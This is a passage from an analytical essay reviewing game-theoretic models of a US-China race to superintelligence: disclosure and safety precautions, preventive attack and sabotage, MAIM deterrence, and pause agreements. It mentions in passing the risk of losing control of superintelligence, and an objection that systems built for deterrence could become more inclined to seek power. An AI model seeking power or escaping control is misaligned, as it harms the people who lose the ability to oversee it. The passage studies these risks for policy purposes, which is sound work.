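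Enmity can be high because two states are old rivals, or because the technology would give the winner great power over the loser. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. They also doubt that even bitter rivals would take many risks to develop a new fighter jet first, because coming second would do them little harm.

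So far, only the winner's precautions have mattered, but in practice the loser may also run dangerous tests before the race ends. Suppose both sides' precautions count equally and neither state knows its own capability. With μ = 1.44, η = 0.9 and the better side certain to win, safety drops from 0.8 to 0.44, and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 56%. Safety drops because part of the benefit of each state's precautions now goes to its rival if the rival wins. It also drops if one side minds a disaster less than the other, because that side takes fewer precautions and its more cautious rival then takes fewer too.

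Historical evidence for this is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as their example of private knowledge and a large gap. On their account, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", the Soviets hoped the Americans would conclude that they were far behind and give up. But the Americans couldn't check the claim, feared that they were behind, and raced. The example is weak evidence because the number of missiles built reveals little about the precautions taken, and because the American build-up outlasted the fear.

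Their evidence on decisiveness has a similar weakness. They point out that physicists published important results on nuclear fission early in the war and began concealing such results once a bomb looked achievable. This shows that governments became more secretive as the race became more predictable, but not that they became less careful.

### More than two competitors

Ignorance protects two states much better than it protects five. In the game of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the risks are as follows:

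| Competitors | None knows its own capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 68% | 74% | 73% |

With five competitors, each has only a one in five chance of winning if it behaves like the others. It therefore loses less by being reckless, since four times out of five somebody else's precautions decide what happens. Information makes little difference because the race is already so dangerous. (If capability matters enough and is private, adding competitors can reduce the risk, since it becomes unlikely that all of them are weak.)

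*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors, using a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a certain number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that reaches it. In this model, the danger depends heavily on how many firms are racing, which may be easier for a government to find out than who is ahead.

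### A follower that could wait

In the games above, each state chooses its precautions once. In a game by Stafford and colleagues, two states repeatedly decide whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it may rise a level by chance. At level 3 the technology is safe and certain to work. At level 2 a state can deploy either its most powerful version or a weaker one that it understands well and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At level 1 it has only the weaker version and doesn't yet understand it well.

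A follower at level 1 therefore has to take a large risk if it wants to compete immediately. If it catches up with a leader at level 2, it can compete with much less risk. Whether catching up makes the race safer depends on the product of two numbers: enmity, and the chance that an attempt with the weaker version ends the race. Under the conditions for their main result on gaps, there are three possibilities:

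- If the product is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe. Where a cautious deployment has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, this means a product of 0.02 or less.
- If it is somewhat higher, the follower waits, but both states deploy once they are level. A tie is then more dangerous than a gap.
- If it is higher still, the follower gambles at once, and a gap is more dangerous than a tie.

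Stafford and colleagues find that bitter enemies are safer when the race between them is close, while Armstrong and colleagues find that they are in the most danger then. The difference comes largely from how much a lead is worth, and neither result is a general rule about close races. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a follower can succeed with an inferior version however far ahead its rival is, which resembles a race with low decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues' equations give the same ordering of a tie and a moderate gap when m = 2.

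Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example with fairly low enmity (0.3), both states always use their most powerful version if it causes a disaster in less than about 17% of attempts. Between 17% and 20%, they can avoid using it unless they are level, and above 20% they can avoid it altogether. Safety research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead them to use a version they had been avoiding, and the total risk would rise. Further improvements would reduce it again. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available, which real rivals might not manage.

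### Do people cut corners when they fall behind?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and every round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

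Whoever had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. People chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90% (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations), and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han later added a group with a 10% maximum risk. It differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, but they contradict themselves about the direction, reporting less Unsafe play in one caption and regression estimates that imply more.

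The finding in the title comes from an analysis they hadn't planned, of how each choice depended on what had happened in the race so far:

| Situation | Odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Opponent chose Unsafe in the last round | 2.3 times as high |
| One step further ahead, after both chose Safe | 26% lower |
| One step further ahead, after choosing Unsafe against a Safe opponent | 19% higher |

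Even the clearest pattern, that people copied their opponents, is less certain than it looks. In the kind of regression the researchers had planned, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The effect of position is weaker still. It was barely significant after two Safe choices (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out what players had done in the first round (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect ran in the opposite direction. Unsafe choices also moved people ahead, which makes the effect of being ahead hard to separate from the habits that put them there. These results are too weak to establish that falling behind drives unsafe development.

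The experiment also does not test whether knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because every player could always see both positions. Testing this would require a second group of players who could see only their own. The setback also harmed only the player who had it, whereas the models are about disasters that harm both sides.

### What else a state can do with the news

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' game, a state can respond to news about its rival only by changing its precautions. It can't work harder or drop out, because the game fixes each side's capability and assumes both are racing. They acknowledge this, and suggest that in a fuller model many states might stay out of the race. If so, public knowledge of a wide gap would be even safer than they calculate, because a follower that quits puts no pressure on the leader. Knowledge of a narrow gap might also do less harm if the leader could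 respond by spending more instead of taking fewer precautions.

States also have some control over what their rivals learn. A leader has good reason to prove a large lead and hide a small one, so voluntary disclosure should reveal mostly large leads, where knowing who is ahead makes a race less dangerous. Espionage can also reveal the small leads that a leader would rather hide.

Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to slow down together, an effect these games leave out. Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a time. But in a related model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they show that detecting a rival's stop more quickly can also tempt each side to wait for the other to stop first.

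All the games in this section also rule out sabotage. Under that assumption, a wide and well-known gap is usually safest, because the follower can do little except accept defeat. A follower that can bomb a laboratory or break into its computers has an alternative to accepting defeat, and if the gap is public, it knows both that it is losing and whose project to attack.

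## When does a state that expects to lose attack the leader's project?

Attacking a rival's project is risky even if it works, because the rival may retaliate. Both states would usually do better if the leader offered the follower concessions, such as territory, trade or a promise never to use the new weapon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why such a bargain can fail even if both sides fully understand it. A state that is about to become much stronger can't guarantee that it will keep its side of the bargain later, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. This is the *commitment problem*, and it can lead to a *preventive attack*, the use of force to stop a rival from gaining a capability it doesn't yet have.

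Suppose two states, A and B, share an income of 100 a year, and B is developing a new weapon. A would have a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 20% chance once B has the weapon. The winner would take all the income permanently, and the war would cost each side the equivalent of 10 a year.

If A and B fight today, A can expect 60 a year and B 20. Any peaceful split that gives A between 60 and 80 is better for both. Once B has the weapon, B can expect 70 from a war, so A will get at most 30. B would promise A 65 a year forever to avoid a war today, since this would leave B with 35 instead of 20. But A knows that B will be able to insist on 70 once it is armed, so A does better by fighting now.

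In this example, going to war to stop the weapon is worthwhile for A if the weapon would lower A's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. The drop is 50 points and the combined losses are 20, so the condition is met.

### How close the rival has to be

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe model a state that is trying to build nuclear weapons and a second state that can see only part of its progress. Unless the two states make a deal, the second keeps watching and attacks when the weapon seems imminent.

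Waiting makes sense because peace is better than war while it lasts. Suppose A makes the offers, as it does in Bas and Coe's model. It then keeps 80 a year while B is unarmed and 30 afterwards, compared with 60 if it attacks. Putting off the attack for a year gains A 20. But if B finishes during that year, A ends up with 30 a year instead of 60, and at an interest rate of 10% this lasting loss is worth 300. A should attack now instead of next year if

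h × L > G

Here h is the chance that B finishes within the year, L is the lasting loss to A if it does, and G is what A gains from another year of peace. With these numbers, A should attack once h passes 20/300, or 6.7%.

B can raise this threshold by giving A more this year. If B gave A the whole 100, A would gain 40 by waiting and the threshold would be 13%. B has nothing more to give, so above 13% no offer can prevent an attack. Robert Powell argued more generally in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a shift in power has to be both large and rapid to cause this kind of war, because a slow shift leaves time to compensate the side that is losing power.

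In practice, A doesn't know h. Suppose B can finish only if its project has reached the last stage, and that it then has a 20% chance of finishing each year. A should attack once it is more than one-third sure that B has reached the last stage. If A attacks at that threshold, two out of three attacks will hit a project that hadn't reached the last stage. If A is slightly less sure, it waits, and B has an almost 7% chance of finishing within the year.

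Both mistakes occur in Bas and Coe's model, where a state may fail to foresee a rival's weapon or may fight a "mistaken" preventive war. They tested the model against history and report that a nuclear programme's progress, together with intelligence estimates of that progress, explains most of what happened between states seeking the bomb and those that might have attacked them.

They also find that delaying a programme can encourage a state to continue it. In the example, suppose A secretly damages B's project and cuts its yearly chance of finishing the last stage from 20% to 5%. That is below the 6.7% threshold, so A no longer has a reason to attack, even if it is certain that B is in the last stage. B now needs 20 years on average instead of five, but it can continue safely.

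Bas and Coe find that better monitoring can also backfire. A likely reason is that a state that expects clearer intelligence next year has more reason to wait for it, which makes the early stages of a programme safer from attack. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a measure that discourages one potential nuclear state may encourage another, so governments have to judge each measure state by state.

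The threat of attack also affects when the two sides can make a deal. In a later paper, Bas and Coe find that the two sides can make one only if a costly conflict would otherwise follow, and that deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems nearly finished. A late deal has to be more generous to the state running the programme. A state that expects a late deal will therefore refuse an early one and keep working, which brings it closer to the point where its rival would attack.

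### Attacking on suspicion

In this example, A knows that B has a project and is unsure only how far it has got. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) considers a state that doesn't know whether its rival is arming at all. If the state could always see the rival start, the rival would expect an attack and wouldn't start, so there would be peace. But if the rival might escape detection, it is tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The state knows this and may attack without proof that the rival is arming.

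They also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to strike a state that isn't arming. For example, suppose an attacker loses 20 by attacking but avoids a loss of 100 if its rival is secretly arming. Attacking on suspicion is worthwhile if the chance that the rival is arming is above 20%. A rival that armed more often than this would certainly be attacked, so it would stop arming, but one that never armed would have nothing to fear and would be tempted to start. The rival therefore arms exactly 20% of the time, and 80% of attacks on suspicion hit a state that isn't arming. If better weapons reduce the attacker's loss to 10, that share rises to 90%.

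Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States feared that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, but Iraq had no such programme. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers more than ten military strikes on nuclear facilities. Many of the targeted programmes were peaceful and open to international inspectors.

The Allies made a similar mistake in the race for the first atomic bomb. In 1943 and 1944, they repeatedly attacked Germany's source of heavy water in Norway because they feared that Germany was ahead. Germany had already given up on building a bomb in time for the war.

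### Hope as a restraint

Bas and Coe's watching state isn't trying to finish first. A follower in a technology race has a project of its own, and the chance that it may still win is a reason not to start a war. This matters for the argument of Katzke and Futerman that a race to superintelligence would invite attack. It runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, because it could defeat even a nuclear power's ability to strike back.
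2. States know this, and they care above all about their own survival.
3. A state that is about to lose the race therefore faces a threat to its survival, and it has to act before the rival finishes, because afterwards it will be too late.
4. It may think it can keep the war limited, since the leader also wants to avoid a nuclear exchange.

Katzke and Futerman assume the first two premises without trying to prove them, because the case for racing depends on them. They conclude that anyone who makes that case should also expect a losing rival to attack. They allow three exceptions. The rival may not realize what superintelligence would mean, the leader may hide the project's progress from it, or the rival may believe it still has a good chance of winning.

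They don't think a leader can rely on any of these. A rival that is unaware of the stakes isn't racing, so there is no need to race against it. The leader would struggle to hide its progress, because rivals could watch the project's energy use, supply chains and researchers. And if the rival still has a good chance of winning, the race must be very close, so the leader doesn't have the extra time for safety work that advocates of racing hope a lead will provide.

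Their answer to the first exception is too quick, because a government can race against a rival that isn't racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that President Trump has promised to keep the United States ahead, while China doesn't yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, China may be holding back partly because it thinks the prize isn't decisive. But it might change its mind when the United States is already far ahead, and would then have much less hope of winning.

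The third exception has the oddest consequence. Suppose a follower values winning at 100, the leader's victory at −100, and an attack, with everything that might follow, at −40. If its chance of winning is w, carrying on with the race is worth

100 × w − 100 × (1 − w) = 200w − 100

The follower should attack if its expected payoff from racing is less than −40, which happens when its chance of winning, w, is below 30%. At 40%, it expects −20 from racing and does not attack. If it then sees proof that its chance is only 10%, its expected payoff from racing falls to −80 and it attacks.

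In a patent race, proof of a large lead makes the follower quit, and in the games about safety it lets the leader be careful. When the follower can attack, the same proof removes its main reason for leaving the leader alone. A leader that wants to avoid an attack may therefore need to hide its lead, although it also has a reason to reveal it, because the follower might then quit.

News about the gap can prevent an attack as well as provoke one. Suppose the follower thinks its chance of winning is equally likely to be 65% or 15%. The average is 40%, so it doesn't attack, but if it learned the truth it would attack half the time, when its chance was 15%. If the two possibilities are instead 45% and 5%, the average is 25% and the follower attacks. Learning the truth would then make it hold back half the time, when its chance was 45%. Whether secrecy makes an attack less likely therefore depends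 on how pessimistic the follower already is.

Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival can keep up with the leader if it can steal the leader's results, and the race then brings the leader little advantage. If the leader's security prevents such theft, the rival has more reason to use force.

Optimism about winning a war makes a state more likely to attack, whereas optimism about winning the race makes it less likely to. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capability, unlike aircraft or missiles, is hard to count, so two states may go to war because each expects to win. One state may also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other has already compromised its computer systems.

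The first premise is still the most disputed. In a more recent essay cited by Rendall and colleagues, from the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their ability to retaliate with countermeasures that would be hard to overcome even with superintelligence. If so, a follower that understood this would have much less to fear from losing. But Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

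Katzke and Futerman offer limited evidence that followers would attack. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The players in a war game don't have to live with the results, so they may well be more willing to fight than a government would. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude from three scenarios that the probability of a preventive war over AGI is low in absolute terms.

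A leader can also make itself less threatening. *Alliances Commitment Problems War* (2021) models states whose new alliance would shift the balance of power. The allies limit their combined strength, or how fast they build it up, to avoid provoking a shared enemy. Where they can't reach such a bargain, the enemy has a reason to attack but seldom does, because the conditions that make a preventive war most attractive also make it unlikely. A leader in a technology race could slow down for the same reason, but this would work only if the follower could see that it had.

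### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If the leader expects an attack, it may decide not to build the technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a system of deterrence on this idea and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, no state would try to gain sole control of superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project by means ranging from covert interference to physical attack.

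IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the reasoning for the United States and China in three steps: China would expect to lose its power and independence if the United States built superintelligence alone, China would therefore threaten or carry out sabotage, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. If each step had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all three would hold only 34% of the time. There would also be a 15% chance that China sabotaged the project and the United States carried on regardless, which is probably the most dangerous outcome.

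The threat depends on what each state can observe and how fast it can act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, compares these with the *breakout time*, the time a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Deterrence can work only if

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

If a rival's intelligence service needs six months to notice a forbidden project and its government needs two more to stop it, the breakout time has to be longer than eight months. According to the agenda, AI systems able to automate AI research could make breakout times very short. States could respond by allowing each other more monitoring, which shortens detection time, or by dismantling computing facilities, which lengthens the breakout time.

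They would also need to agree on a red line that outsiders can monitor. A rival can watch for dangerous progress if it requires a very large computing effort, but may see nothing until it is too late if it requires only modest extra work on an existing system. A project also has to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but open enough for a rival government to see what it is doing and stop it.

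*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* casts doubt on whether the threat is credible, arguing that neither country could hit the other's AI effort hard enough without using nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence on a rival's progress is unreliable and that there is no clear threshold at which a state would know it had to act.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take the idea more seriously but raise several objections. One is that threatened sabotage would probably only slow AI down, because algorithms and chips would keep improving until a state no longer needed the large, visible data centres that its rivals could threaten. They reply that a delay is still useful, since it gives researchers time to find ways of controlling the technology and governments time to prepare for it.

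A more serious objection is that the threat could start a war. Covert sabotage may stop working as projects become better protected, leaving only open force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training a forbidden system there. They answer that racing also raises the risk of nuclear war, and that they can't tell which risk is greater.

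Deterrence also requires both sides to believe beforehand that the threat of attack is real. A government won't hold back unless it thinks its rivals see its project as a mortal danger and will act on that view. If it doubts that superintelligence is possible, or that anyone would go to war over it, it may unknowingly take its project past the point at which rivals would attack.

Their last objection is that states trying to deter each other may build AI systems to work against a powerful enemy, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think states might build such systems anyway, so they leave open how much difference deterrence would make.

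Visibility therefore has to come early. If both governments know from the start that a bid for superintelligence will be visible, neither has much reason to begin, as in Debs and Monteiro's peaceful case. If one is already far ahead when the other first gets a clear view, the follower learns that it is losing while there may still be time to attack. To avoid an attack, the leader would then have to stop and show that it had stopped, so verification would matter as much as deterrence.

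### Who sabotages whom

States can also sabotage each other without any system of deterrence. In Root's one-round game, the United States and China do so although both would grow faster if they cooperated. To illustrate with numbers that aren't Root's, suppose each country grows by 4 if nobody interferes, and sabotage lowers the saboteur's growth by 1 and its rival's by 3. A country that cares only about its own growth should never sabotage. But if it cares just as much about its lead over the rival, sabotage is worthwhile whatever the rival does, because it loses 1 in growth and gains 2 in lead. If both countries reason this way, neither grows at all.

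Root then makes the game more realistic by adding repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring. Each addition makes the situation less stable. The effect of repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition usually helps cooperation by letting each side punish the other later. Perhaps it doesn't help here because a side that gained a decisive weapon wouldn't need to fear later punishment.

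The contest formula used earlier helps show when sabotage is most tempting. If decisiveness is 5 and sabotage lowers the rival's performance by 0.1, a saboteur that was level with its rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 62%. One that was 0.6 behind raises its chance only from 5% to 8%. Minor sabotage therefore helps most in a close race, while a follower far behind gains little unless it can do major damage. A follower that still hopes to win may avoid starting a war but still have reason to interfere in smaller ways.

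Kai Konrad's *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (2000) shows that sabotage becomes less attractive as the number of competitors grows, because the saboteur uses its own resources while all the target's other rivals share the benefit. Eliminating one of two equal competitors raises the other's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, but eliminating one of ten raises each survivor's chance only from 10% to 11%. Kong-Pin Chen's *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (2003) finds that the most able contestants attract the most sabotage, so the best one doesn't necessarily have the best chance of winning. Together, these results suggest that a race between two powers with one clear leader is especially prone to sabotage, though Konrad studied lobbying and Chen studied office promotions, and war isn't possible in either setting.

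Burdette and Demelash judge, however, that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. They may well be right, because a state that already had AGI would know what it was worth and might expect an easier victory, while a follower would have to act on a forecast. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb, but it expected that monopoly to last longer than it did.

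### How much time an attack buys

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. For years many people treated the raid as a model of successful prevention because Iraq never built a nuclear weapon.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) and concluded that the Osirak raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path, but also led it to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. Ten years later, though the programme was very inefficient, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed stopped it.

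The delay is hard to estimate because nobody knows what Iraq would have done with the reactor. The raid gained Israel several years if Iraq would otherwise have built a bomb in the 1980s, but it made an Iraqi bomb more likely if Iraq would have continued without a serious weapons programme, as Braut-Hegghammer's account suggests it might have.

The estimates after the attacks on Iran in June 2025 differed even more. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. In a first assessment that leaked within days, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the delay to Iran's programme at a few months. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said the delay would be many years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International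 Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. On 2 July a Pentagon spokesman estimated the delay at one to two years.

Some of the disagreement arose because people were measuring different things. A country can restart a few centrifuges long before it has rebuilt an industry, and it can make enough uranium for a bomb before it has a weapon that works. The officials also had reasons to make the strikes look successful. But the biggest unknown was what had happened to the highly enriched uranium, about 440 kilograms, that Iran had before the attack. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors in early July, which made it harder for outsiders to learn where the material was.

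In terms of the inequality h × L > G, the strikes probably lowered the chance that Iran would finish a bomb within the year, but they also made that chance harder to estimate. A state that attacks to gain time may therefore have to decide sooner, and with worse information, whether to attack again.

The attackers in these cases also had an easier task than a follower in a technology race would. The United States has nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly does, so neither needed to overtake its target, but a follower must overtake the leader to win. If the follower is two years behind and its attack delays the leader by one year, it is still a year behind. With a decisiveness of 1 and the gap measured in years, its chance of winning rises from 12% to 27%. With a decisiveness of 5, it rises from almost nothing to less than 1%. The attack also gives the leader a reason to attack in return.

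## When will rivals agree to slow down, and can the agreement hold?

Two states that fear an exchange of attacks can agree to slow down instead. Whether they do depends partly on what each expects to happen without a deal. A state that is sure of winning has little reason to give up its lead, while one that could easily lose may want an agreement to reduce that risk.

### Does it help if nobody knows who would win?

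Say that winning is worth 100 to each state, losing is worth −150, and an agreement to stop is worth 0. A state whose chance of winning is w then expects 100w − 150(1 − w) from racing. This is negative when w is below 60%, so both states prefer to stop if the leader's chance is below 60%. A leader with an 80% chance expects 50 from racing, so it refuses the agreement.

Now suppose one state has an 80% chance of winning and the other 20%, but neither knows which of them is ahead. Each puts its own chance at 50%, expects to lose 25 by racing, and signs the agreement. If they had known the true odds, there would have been no deal. Scholars of international regimes call this ignorance the *veil of uncertainty*. States accept common rules more easily when they can't tell whom the rules will favour. But they may learn the odds after they sign, and a state that then discovers it is ahead will want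 to get out.

Close rivals are in a similar position even if they know exactly how close they are. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1, and many Americans called for their country to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025) drew the opposite conclusion in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should probably run if the opponent has all ten miles to go, but two runners who start level should call the race off if they can.

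They add that the AI race may have "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the one before. Level rivals would then gain little from a small lead, which the other side could cancel by matching the investment. In the footrace, by contrast, an inch is enough to win everything, so a burst of speed is worth a great deal to a runner who is level. Close rivals may therefore have the most to gain from a truce and also a strong temptation to break it.

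Optimism can also prevent a truce. If each state in the first example thought it had a 65% chance of winning, each would expect to gain 12.5 by racing and would refuse to stop, although at even odds each would expect to lose 25. The study of about 2,000 national security officials described earlier found that they were far too sure of their judgments. Such overconfidence differs from optimism about one's own side, but a government that is wrongly certain of where it stands sees no need for insurance.

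### How a pause can succeed or fail

Roussel and colleagues' model can be used to compare the value of a truce with the temptation to break it. Each state either races or pauses. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, while a winner that paused faces no such risk. Pausing slows a state down without stopping it, so one state eventually wins even if both pause. A mutual pause in this model is therefore closer to an agreement to go carefully than to a ban.

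A safe win is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 0 if the race is winner-takes-all. If control is lost, each state loses C, which can be much larger than 1. Which of four outcomes occurs depends on C and on how far ahead the leader is. The ranges below come from the formulas with technological uncertainty (σ) set to 0.1. The right-hand column is for a leader that would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice.

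| Outcome | Level states | Leader with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.0 |
| Both pause, but only if they trust each other | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Leader pauses, follower races | Never | C from 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.7 |

In the third and least familiar outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the leader pauses while the follower races. The leader would still win two times in three, so it pauses to avoid the danger. The follower accepts the danger because racing raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%.

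Roussel and colleagues say that the pressure to race is greatest when the states are nearly level. Their formulas suggest a slightly different pattern, in which a mutual pause is easiest to sustain at an exact tie, because a follower gives up less by gambling. If C is 2, level states can both pause, provided they trust each other. But once the leader's chance of winning exceeds 58%, the follower races whatever the leader does, and the leader races too unless its chance is above about 85%. The pattern supports Goldstein and Salib, though it also means that a fairly small lead can ruin the deal.

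The effect of uncertainty is clearest when the two states are level. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, a mutual pause becomes possible when C reaches 0.76 instead of 1.6, and pausing becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, when C reaches 2.2 instead of 8.9. Racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82% at the lower σ, but only to 68% at the higher one. A state therefore gains less by cheating, so a smaller fear of disaster is enough to prevent it. Making victory less valuable has a similar effect. With σ at 0.1, if the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, a mutual pause becomes possible at a C of about 0.8.

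In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, one state always gets superintelligence and σ is the inverse of decisiveness, although they describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. They therefore show that restraint is easier when luck plays a larger part in who wins. They don't model doubt about who is ahead, but they conjecture that it would also help, citing Armstrong and colleagues. The clearest benefit in that work, however, comes from states not knowing even their own strength.

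They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would raise C. Their evidence includes opinion polls, open letters from researchers, an American executive order of October 2023 and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries backed in November. This evidence shows that people are worried, but not that any government would give up a lead. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

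### An agreement to stop altogether

In Abraham and colleagues' game, two countries that hold back still build AGI, so a country tempted to cheat has to consider how much cheating would improve its odds.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, considers an agreement not to build superintelligence at all. A state that breaks the agreement while its rival keeps it is certain to finish first, so its only worry is whether it can control what it builds.

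Let W be the value of winning, D the value of a disaster (a negative number) and q the chance of a disaster. Breaking the agreement is worth (1 − q)W + qD, and keeping it is worth 0. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

q > W / (W + |D|)

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma is at 10%. With W = 10, D = −90 and defeat by a rival's safe system worth −10, two equally matched states face these payoffs:

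| | Disaster risk of 5% | Disaster risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state builds | 5 | −10 |
| Only the rival builds | −14 | −26 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |

At 5% this is a prisoner's dilemma, because building pays whatever the rival does. At 20% it is a trust dilemma.

The crossover doesn't depend on who is ahead or on how bad it would be to lose, so an agreement could hold even if defeat would be terrible. But the leading state's odds of winning still affect whether it wants an agreement. With the same numbers, a state that would win 90% of the time prefers an open race to a mutual stop if the disaster risk is below about 8%. A government that doesn't know it is that far ahead would be easier to persuade.

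The argument also depends on both governments taking the danger seriously. If one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 5%, the second will cheat, and the first should expect it to. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both countries see the same risks. The two governments may also value victory differently. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see building it as a matter of personal survival. If a government values winning as much as it fears a disaster, the crossover is 50%.

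In a trust dilemma, a state that is sure its rival has stopped has no wish to cheat, so a treaty depends more on verification than on punishment. In a prisoner's dilemma, the treaty needs punishment as well. Abraham and colleagues study punishment in a many-round version of their game. AGI may arrive in any round, and until then both countries benefit from ordinary progress in AI. Both hold back until one cheats, and then both race permanently.

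The earlier payoffs from AGI, with a shared cost of 1, made a single round a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the game now repeats with those payoffs, and ordinary progress brings each country 1 a round if both hold back and 0.8 if both race. If only one races, it gets 1.5 and the other gets 0.5. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, keeping the agreement is worth 15 and breaking it about 13. At 50%, keeping it is worth 7 and breaking it 7.35. The agreement fails once the chance passes about 37%, because there may be no later rounds in which to punish cheating.

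So an agreement that holds while the goal seems far away may break down as the goal gets closer. Governments that expect to learn later who is ahead have another reason to sign early. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives a detailed plan for stopping in advance, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricted dangerous research and the scale of AI training, while people kept access to current, safe applications.

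### Paying the follower in technology

A follower may have little interest in a freeze that leaves it permanently behind. In a draft paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether the leader could share knowledge in exchange for the follower's restraint. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't making bombs.

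In the model, two states do AI research. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit, and any discovery at the frontier may be the breakthrough that ends the race. Research also causes accidents that harm both states. Under the deal, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the follower one of its older discoveries, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both are free to race.

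The follower gets a growing stock of tested technology for free, and the leader is certain to finish first. Both have fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

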